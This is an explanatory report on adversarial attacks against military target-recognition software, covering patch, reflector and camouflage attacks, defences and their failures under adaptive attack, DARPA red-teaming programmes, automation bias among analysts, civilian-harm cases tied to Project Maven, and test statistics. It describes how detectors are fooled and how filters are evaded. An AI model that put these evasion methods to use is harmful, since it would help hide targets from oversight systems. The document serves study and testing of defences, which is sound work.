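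In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a radar image classifier tolerated very little noise. On a sample of 500 MSTAR chips, smoothing with a noise level of 0.002 gave 99.45% accuracy, but a level of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, gave 28.91%. The lighter noise gave little protection against a many-step attack, which cut accuracy to 11.45% by changing each pixel by at most half a grey level. Smoothing requires a classifier that works on noisy images, which this one did not, so training with more noise might improve the results.

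Brignac and colleagues propose a different kind of vote, in which a generative model redraws the vehicle as the radar might see it from ten other angles and the classifier labels each picture. Accuracy was 94.72% without an attack. With three reflecting points added to the vehicle, it was 85.63%, compared with 30.51% for the undefended classifier. The radius formula assumes random noise, so it gives no guarantee for this defence. The figures show only how well the defence resists the attacks tested, and a severe test would have to design its attack against the generator and the classifier together. A generator that has learned only ten vehicle types may also redraw an eleventh as one of the ten.

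Certifying one image by smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and leaves a small chance of certifying the image wrongly. At 10,000 runs each, a million image chips would need ten billion runs. *RRISE* (2026) describes a second network that estimates the certified radius in a single run, with close to the same certified accuracy, so speed is becoming less of an obstacle than the size of the radius. Smoothing was also designed for classifiers, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out, and a detector has to place bounding boxes correctly as well as assign the right labels.

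### Filters, and attackers who know about them

Other defences leave the model unchanged and act on its input. An attack detector checks images for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious ones. Input cleaning tries to remove the attack, for example by compressing the image or blanking out anything that looks like a patch.

Such defences often do well in their designers' own tests. Suppose a filter rejects any image with too much fine-grained noise, and catches 95% of adversarial examples made without knowledge of the filter. An attacker who knows about it can look for a change that fools the classifier and also stays under the noise limit. The search can account for both because the filter is just another calculation on the same pixels.

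*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) studies the papers and source code of thirteen defences, looks for reasons each might fail, and builds attacks based on them. It argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong test by an attacker who has adapted to the defence. It does not conclude that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

Such tests once needed scarce experts. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the descriptions and code of 51 defences, and the best agent of early 2025 broke them 21% of the time. Models are much better now, so vendors have little excuse for skipping the test.

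A military defender may keep its filter secret, and Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much protection that secrecy provides. They used 843 images of a side street, apparently the one where Du and colleagues had tested their roof patches. They made one patch against the undefended detector and others with knowledge of the retrained detectors. The table shows the average confidence score for the cars. The detector normally reports a car only if its score is above 0.5.

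| Detector | No patch | Patch made without knowing the defence | Patch made with knowledge of the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | – |
| Retrained on the street, alone or with smoothing, patch removal or compression | 0.91–0.96 | 0.31–0.48 | 0.14–0.30 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Secrecy helped, but not enough to raise the average car's score above the threshold. The last column overstates the filters' protection, because the attacker knew the retrained detector behind them but had not designed the patch to get past the filters. Compression removes fine detail, but printable patches are already smooth, so it changes them little. In one picture, the patch remover found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch the remover had blanked out.

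The results look more favourable when measured by average precision. Even with an informed patch, the retrained detector scored 0.95, because it still ranked the cars above nearly everything else in the street. Lowering the detection threshold would have let it find most of them. That may work for a fixed camera on a familiar street, but in a search of a million chips it could produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

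An attack detector adds its own false alarms. If it wrongly rejected 1% of those million chips, someone would have to check 10,000 images.

### Teaching the detector to ignore the street

Wang and colleagues' method changes the training images instead. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a square of random pixels on each car. The random squares alone raised the confidence score under an informed patch from 0.14 to 0.25. Blacking out the background raised it to 0.59, but the detector then falsely reported cars all over ordinary scenes. A final round of training that included the original images stopped these false detections.

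Much of the detector's weakness seems to have come from its reliance on the background, as with the MSTAR networks that recognised a vehicle by the ground around it. The remedy needs no new labels, which makes it attractive for military use.

The defence has limits. When the researchers varied their own attack, the strongest version cut the confidence score to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. With printed patches on real cars, the average was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the retrained detector, but those patches had been made without knowledge of the defence. Tests with motion blur showed a weakness that doesn't appear in the main results. On blurred images without a patch, the defence's average score was 0.65, while ordinary retraining gave 0.95. A drone that shakes might therefore perform better without the defence if the enemy rarely uses patches.

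### Second sensors, second looks and refusals

A second sensor helps if whatever fools the first doesn't also fool the second. Suppose a camera detector and a radar detector each miss 20% of the launchers in an area. If their misses are unrelated, the two together will miss only 4%. If they miss the same launchers, perhaps because a net over them blocks light and scatters radar, the two together will still miss 20%.

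The result also depends on how the software combines the answers. If it flags anything that either detector reports, it misses 4% of the launchers in the first case but raises the false alarms of both. If it flags only what both report, false alarms become rare, but it misses 36%, and an opponent can hide by fooling just one sensor. Triage software should usually follow the first rule, but the second is safer for bystanders when a weapon picks its own target.

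Errors are most likely to be independent when the sensors rely on different physics. A printed pattern hardly affects a radar, and a corner reflector is plainly visible to a camera. Two models that use the same photograph are a poor substitute, since Fang and colleagues' camouflage fooled detectors it was not made for. Two different sensors can still share a weakness if one network processes data from both but depends mainly on one, or if the same people mislabelled the training images for both.

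The same reasoning applies to repeated looks. If a detector missed a launcher half the time, it would miss it in all of ten independent looks only about once in a thousand. But ten successive frames from a hovering drone share the same angle, light and paint, so the last nine add little to the first. A look from another direction adds much more. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, decals that worked from nearly overhead never succeeded at tilts beyond 60°.

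Reflectors designed to work from all sides are harder to counter by comparing passes from different directions. The four in the study by Lemeire and colleagues fooled a radar classifier 69.1% of the time. Even if the errors from different directions were independent, three passes would all be wrong a third of the time. The classifier might name a different vehicle on each pass, though, and that disagreement would be a reason to call an analyst.

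Software can also reject an image instead of classifying it. Rejecting images with low confidence scores stops few attacks, because adversarial examples often get high scores. It makes more sense to reject images for a reason that the opponent can't easily control, such as an unfamiliar viewing angle. A person then has to review the rejected images, because otherwise an opponent could hide a launcher by getting its image rejected. An opponent could also provoke rejections to waste analysts' time. If the software rejected 2% of a million chips, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours.

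### Would a newer kind of model help?

Replacing a CNN with a transformer is not a defence in itself. Pixel attacks on MSTAR fooled transformers about as often as CNNs. The simulated jammer was less effective against a transformer, so the choice of model may matter for particular attacks. Changing the model can make an attack built for the old one fail, but only until the opponent adapts.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues still prefer CNNs for radar because transformers need more computing power and larger labelled datasets. Few labelled radar images are public, so a government with its own archive might reach a different conclusion.

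Larger networks can be slightly more robust. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, the larger of two networks with the same adversarial training scored 48.3% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the smaller one scored 43.5%. The larger one was also about two points better on unaltered photographs.

Results for large pretrained models have so far been discouraging, even though these models were trained on far more varied images. The pretrained radar model that Shaya tested was better than an ordinary CNN at exploiting the background, and Fang and colleagues' camouflage also fooled language models that accept images. A model's size alone is no evidence that it will resist an attack, though a pretrained model may still be a good starting point for adversarial training.

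### What DARPA has tried

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on the problem. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019. DARPA (2019) said the programme was needed because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. The agency wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios (DARPA, *GARD*).

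GARD's public products are mainly tools for testing. They include Armory, a testing platform; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library; APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical patches; and a self-study course from Google in which learners break deliberately simple defences. According to DARPA (2021), Armory tests defences against known attacks and lets researchers alter the scenarios. This helps researchers compare defences, but a defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against one designed for it.

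The GARD programme was winding down by March 2024, with $10 million requested for that fiscal year and nothing for the next, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no figures for their performance and named no military system that used them.

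The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack and aims to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to test military systems under field conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Laboratory researchers usually control the data and can see inside the model, and their results may not carry over to a battlefield, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

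SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a 24-month plan for DARPA's SABER programme. After four months of preparation, the red team would spend nine months testing unmanned ground vehicles, then repeat the work with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The rules reflect this criticism, and DARPA confirms in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that tampering with the environment in which a model runs counts as a valid attack.

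BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet, and Kitware's contract could run until 2028.

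SABER's red team will study autonomous vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years. Even a full set of published results would therefore provide little direct evidence about triage software such as Maven, which analysts use to review images that come largely from satellites.

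## Will the human reviewer catch the errors?

An analyst who looks at a flagged timber lorry can see that it isn't a missile launcher and reject the flag. But if the software misses a real launcher, the analyst may never see the image. Human review therefore gives the least protection against attacks that hide vehicles.

Psychologists who study automation similarly distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

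### How an attack looks from the queue

In the earlier invented example, a detector searched 1,000,000 image chips for 200 targets. At the lower threshold, it found 180 of them and raised about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose an opponent treats half the targets with paint, nets or reflectors, so that the detector finds 30% of those instead of 90%. It still finds 90 of the 100 untreated targets, but only 30 of the 100 treated ones.

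| | No attack | Half the targets treated |
|---|---|---|
| Targets shown to the analyst | 180 | 120 |
| False alarms shown to the analyst | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 15% | 11% |
| Targets never shown | 20 | 80 |

The number of misses quadruples, but the queue shrinks only from about 1,180 flags to 1,120. In a typical batch of 100 flags, 11 are now real targets instead of 15. Even without an attack, about one batch in seven would contain 11 or fewer, so one such batch would not alarm a reviewer.

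Over the whole search, the number of confirmed targets falls by a third. A careful analyst might notice that, but could easily conclude that the vehicles had left. If the opponent treats all its launchers and none of its trucks, the queue will look much as usual but contain few launchers.

Checking unflagged chips would help a little. With 80 targets among 998,880 unflagged chips, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one, compared with 18% before the attack. Checking the sample would take one person 83 hours at 30 seconds per chip, and it would work only if the person could recognise the treated vehicle.

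Decoys that fool only the software are much easier to deal with. A thousand extra false alarms would take the reviewer about eight hours to check, but the reviewer would at least see them.

### Experiments with aircraft and advice

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested how people respond to advice about a picture they can see. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. Most then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

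In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, while those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because few participants scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

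Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. We can therefore learn more from the experiment about who defers to a machine than about how often a competent analyst would let it overrule good evidence.

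In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The paper describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets were also much better at the task, with practice scores of 77% correct compared with 52% for the public. They still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the experiment can't show whether military training caused the difference.

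Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the system agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

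Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Relying more on a tested system is normally sensible, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. An adversarial attack could put an analyst in the same position, with a system that had earned trust in tests but was wrong about the vehicle on the screen.

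Reliable automation can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In triage, the effect may depend on the threshold. When six flags in seven are false, an analyst gets used to rejecting them and may start to dismiss real targets as well. At a higher threshold, where most flags are real, the analyst can get into the habit of accepting them.

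Both kinds of mistake have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The system's operators customarily relied on its automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

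The aircraft experiments differ from triage in two important ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a box the software has already drawn and labelled. The experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly a label influences a reviewer. Every picture also contained an aircraft, so participants didn't have to find a rare object in a mostly empty scene.

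People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Software cues could reduce this effect by directing attention to likely targets, or make it worse by discouraging people from looking elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission. A more useful experiment would give trained imagery analysts large scenes with very few targets, leave some of those targets without a box, and compare the results with an unaided search of the same scenes.

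### What people miss without the software

Even a detector under attack can be far better than no detector. In ten hours, an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each chip could look at 1,200 of the million. If the analyst chose them at random, they would contain an average of 0.24 targets. In about the same time, the analyst could review the attacked detector's whole queue, which contains 120 targets. Analysts don't choose chips at random, so the actual advantage would be smaller.

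People also miss things in footage they do watch. Manson told Bateman that, before Project Maven, one team of five stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson). The software later began to detect people the human screeners had not seen.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes a live American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong at the time, so a tool can be useful even when it is usually wrong. The example doesn't show how often the software helped overall, because there is no count of people whom the screeners saw and the software missed.

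### The van at Barisha

Three documented cases connect Maven to strikes that killed or reportedly killed civilians. None shows an adversarial attack, and no one has established that a wrong label caused the deaths in any of them.

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. American aircraft fired on a van on a nearby road, killing two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maiming a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

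Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) writes that the software detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), which drew on a redacted copy of the Pentagon's file, the troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. approaching a junction where American forces had just fought. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 m along the road before anyone tried to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 m in front of it. NPR calculates that, even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it.

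US Central Command says the men were combatants who ignored the warning. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, said that a normal reaction would have been to stop and turn around, but that the men accelerated towards the helicopter, according to Airwars. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon reported that it could not establish what had exploded. The military found no evidence that the men were armed. Central Command called the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible", and the Pentagon never released the results of a later review.

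If Maven detected a vehicle, it was right, and a perfect image classifier would have produced the same detection. People took about a minute to make the disputed judgement that the vehicle's occupants were hostile. The software may still have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to a van that people would otherwise have overlooked. Checking the label against the picture would not have prevented the strike. The troops needed more time or another source of information about who was inside.

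### The strikes in Iraq

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We’ve been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as the victim. The US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

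Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The two answers are consistent if "no indication" meant only that investigators had found no record of AI use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none examined the technology used to select the target. Moore's quoted remark is also too general to show that software found this car.

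Even proof that Maven had detected the car would not show that the detection was wrong. The car may have been the intended target, and al-Rawi may have died because he was too close to it. That would point to a failure to check for bystanders rather than to recognise a vehicle. The case mainly shows that, two years after the strike, the military could not say whether AI had helped to select the target.

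### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation, published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Airwars counts alleged American strikes and gives a minimum number of civilians killed. According to The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, Airwars compiles its records from the US military's statements, internal military documents, Somali news reports, photographs, videos and social media.

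The table's figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. The deaths per strike are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

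Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be partly or wholly due to chance, because there were only 64 strikes in the earlier period.

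Looser rules could explain much of what remains. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Intercept article describes these changes and says it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from the available cases.

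Maven also arrived before people began to rely on it. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and only later began to find it helpful. Some of the strikes in the "after" period may therefore have taken place while it was switched off.

Later strike totals also suggest that policy matters more than software. *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command counted 63 strikes in 2019, an annual record that stood until 2025, when the total reached 124. Maven spread widely through the military between those years, but the annual count did not exceed 63 until the year Trump returned to office.

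Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who promise that AI will save civilian lives, but the same figures are not evidence that Maven increased harm. The headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but encourages readers to infer that AI caused the rise. Researchers testing that would need to know which strikes used a Maven detection, then compare them with other strikes in the same months under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses that information.

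The military disputes the death toll itself. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020, Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. It later raised its total to four deaths. Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

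The Intercept article does not include the Pentagon's response to the new analysis. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

Careful human preparation can also fail. The strike that killed the woman and child came after months of what the military calls target development. A Pentagon investigation concluded that the unit had followed standard procedures, according to documents published by The Intercept.

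### What a useful review requires

Reviewers need enough time to reach their own judgement. One officer told Manson about approving Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An Israeli intelligence source similarly reported spending 20 seconds on each target from Lavender, a program that identified suspected militants. But Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

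Some flags need less review time than others. In the example without an attack, a first pass through 1,180 flags at 30 seconds each would take about ten hours. If that pass removed the false alarms, spending five more minutes on each of the 180 remaining targets would take 15 hours. One person could review the whole queue in about 25 hours. The second check would be worthwhile before a strike but might be excessive for a routine count of trucks.

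The reviewer also has to see the original image, including the area around the suspected target, and earlier pictures of the same place. A tight crop with a box and a confidence score encourages the reviewer to confirm the label. A wider view might also reveal bystanders. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent (*‘We want to use it for everything’*, 2026) that commanders should be able to directly examine the intelligence behind their strikes. She also fears that people will lose the skill of identifying targets as machines do more of the work.

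Software designers could have reviewers label the image before they see the machine's answer. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs encourage people to verify an answer independently, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Labeling first would slow the work, but a supervisor could require it for a random share of flags and for every proposed strike.

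A second source is useful only if it could contradict the detector, as a different kind of sensor or a report from someone on the ground could. At Barisha, the missing information was about the men in the van, and another picture of its roof would not have supplied it.

Reviewers must be free to reject a detection, or to ask for more time, without having to prove the software wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause the same harm as automation bias if its procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An hourly quota of decisions could have that effect even if the written rules let reviewers refuse.

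None of these measures recovers a target the software never flagged, so analysts have to spend some of their time on unflagged images. Checking a random sample of these is a slow way to find rare objects, so it would make sense to also check places where another source reports activity but the detector finds nothing. Such a disagreement may be the only visible sign that an opponent has hidden something from the model.

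The system should keep a record of each detection, including the model version, the confidence score, the image, the reviewer's decision and how long the review took. This record should stay in the file of any strike that follows. NGA already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, according to The Independent. If the strike files had included such a notice, Central Command could have told Airwars whether software had helped to find the car in Iraq.

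Logs would also show whether reviewers were checking the flags. In a queue where about 85% of flags are false, a reviewer who accepts nearly all of them within a few seconds is not checking them. But outsiders could not link the use of AI to civilian harm from those logs alone. They would also need a reliable account of whom each strike had killed, and Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

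## What could testing show before a system is fielded?

Testing can show how often a recogniser fails under conditions like those of the test. It can also uncover some weaknesses an opponent might use, but it can't prove that no others remain. Reviewers rarely see the targets the software misses, so testers have to measure the miss rate beforehand, on images whose contents they already know.

### Deciding what the system is for

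Testers first need a precise statement of the intended use. "Detects missile launchers" is too vague. A more useful statement might require the software to find at least 90% of launchers in daylight satellite photographs with 30 cm pixels, with no more than one false alarm per 1,000 image chips, and specify that analysts will review every flag. Software that met this requirement might still be unfit to guide a weapon.

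The numbers matter because developers train systems to achieve whatever the contract rewards. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose maker is rewarded for catching attacks. The maker then penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it.

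According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of Air Force AI testing, Project Maven started without formal performance requirements for its models. After several rounds of tests, including live flights, a model was accepted mainly because the Maven team and its users agreed that it had performed well enough. Users know their own needs, but those who urgently want a tool may accept worse performance than they would have required in advance.

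The next step is to list the operating conditions. Six viewing angles, five backgrounds, four kinds of weather, three sensors and ten vehicle types make 3,600 combinations, and running 300 trials of each would take more than a million trials. Testers therefore have to choose, and should favour the combinations that matter most for the intended use and those an opponent can easily create, such as a launcher parked under trees.

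### Holding out places, vehicles and sensors

If testers split a collection of images at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set, much as they do in MSTAR. A better test uses places, vehicles and sensors that were left out of training entirely. Images from an unfamiliar airfield show whether the model has been relying on the ground around the target. Images of a second T-72 with different fittings show whether it has learned the type or just one tank. Images from a new sensor show whether it depends on the first one's resolution or noise. Changing all three at once comes closest to the conditions of a new war, but changing them one at a time makes a failure easier to explain.

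The vendor shouldn't see the test images. Maven's vendors supplied their own results, but according to the National Academies, Maven repeated the tests on images it had withheld from them. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a vendor submits 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, so testers need a supply of fresh images.

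Testers should then report accuracy and calibration separately for each condition, because a single average can hide poor performance in one of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image-and-text model, not a CNN, on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The paper links the differences to video quality, though three videos are too few to rule out other causes.

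Someone normally has to look through a system's mistakes by hand to find out which conditions cause them. Alblas and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to automate this. Their program uses the same image-and-text model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It subtracts the average list for that type of object from each image's list, which should leave mostly information about the surroundings, and groups the results. A language model then describes what the images in each group have in common.

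In photographs of dogs, the program could identify disturbances the researchers added on purpose. In military images, it grouped vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. The researchers conclude that such programs could speed up the work but can't yet do it alone.

Breaking results down by condition also produces false warnings. If testers check 20 conditions and each check has a 5% chance of a false warning, they should expect about one. They should repeat the test on new images before concluding that a condition such as snow degrades the system's performance.

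### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the software fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If the software completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim that it fails at most 1% of the time. A claim of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than claimed, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 1% would then need about 470 trials.

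Measuring a miss rate requires a real target in each trial, and real targets are scarce. Testers can easily collect 3,000 image chips of empty fields, but they cannot easily find 3,000 missile launchers to image.

Most recognisers also miss too many targets to pass a test without a failure. If the software misses 30 of 300 targets, its true miss rate is probably between 7% and 14%. If 20 of those targets stood in snow and it missed two, the observed miss rate in snow is also 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 3% to 30%. A test large enough to estimate the overall miss rate may therefore still give a poor estimate for snow.

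These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames of three trucks are not independent, because software that recognises a truck in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. In the extreme case, it recognises each truck in every frame or in none. The test then amounts to three trials, and the upper bound is 63% instead of 0.1%.

Real tests usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

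n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per vehicle, and r measures how alike the results for one vehicle are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different vehicles) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 frames of each truck and an r of 0.1, the 3,000 frames give about as much information as 30 independent trials.

Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on model vehicles. The decals never succeeded within the simulated range of heights, which shows how much the way results are counted matters.

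| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound on the decals' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of photographs | 21 | 13% |
| A camera position | 7 | 35% |
| A model vehicle | 2 | 78% |

The researchers report the first bound, and the other two follow from the same formula. The third bound is probably too pessimistic, because the view of a vehicle changes between positions. But one position can account for most of a result. The decals lowered the detector's confidence score by an average of 0.024, but by 0.003 when one of the seven positions was excluded.

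Their simulated test had 2,534 views but only three vehicles. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew three vehicles at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so they could distinguish an effect from zero only if it appeared on each vehicle separately. Adding a few vehicles would have helped much more than adding thousands of views.

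Simulation makes it easy to add objects. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, generated 1,000 radar images of each of 715 simulated objects. The count probably overstates the variety, because every object was a cylinder, a cone, a domed cylinder or an hourglass.

### Why an average doesn't limit an opponent

Suppose a detector misses 1% of ordinary targets but 60% of those under a particular kind of net. If 1% of the targets in the test are under such nets, the overall miss rate is 1.6%. An opponent who discovers the weakness can cover every target with one and raise the miss rate to 60%. More trials with the same mix of targets would only make the 1.6% estimate more precise.

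A system that completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure could still have a weakness that affects one image in 1,000. If the weakness depends on something a vehicle crew can reproduce, such as the position of a few metal plates, the crew can exploit it every time.

The Pentagon's guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. Under a standard test plan, testers measure performance at selected points and estimate what happens between them. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know the exceptions in advance, such as flight near the speed of sound. A learned model can change its answer abruptly after a small change in the image, and no theory predicts where this will happen. According to the Department of Defense, standard plans therefore tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is.

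To look for the worst case, testers can use the result of each trial to choose the next. If a decal lowers the detector's score slightly, they move it, change its colours or view it from a different height, and keep whatever lowers the score further. The share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because the testers chose the trials to produce failures. A search that finds no failures may also have missed them. A buyer needs both this kind of search and a test that estimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

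### What an attack test has to state

An attack's success rate means little without the conditions under which the testers obtained it.

| Item | What the testers should state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker has the model's weights, can submit images and see the answers, or has only a substitute model |
| Budget | The permitted change to each pixel, or the number and size of decals or reflectors, as well as the number of attempts, the time and the cost |
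| Physical limits | Which colours the printer can produce, where objects can go, and what the attacker knows about the sensor's position |
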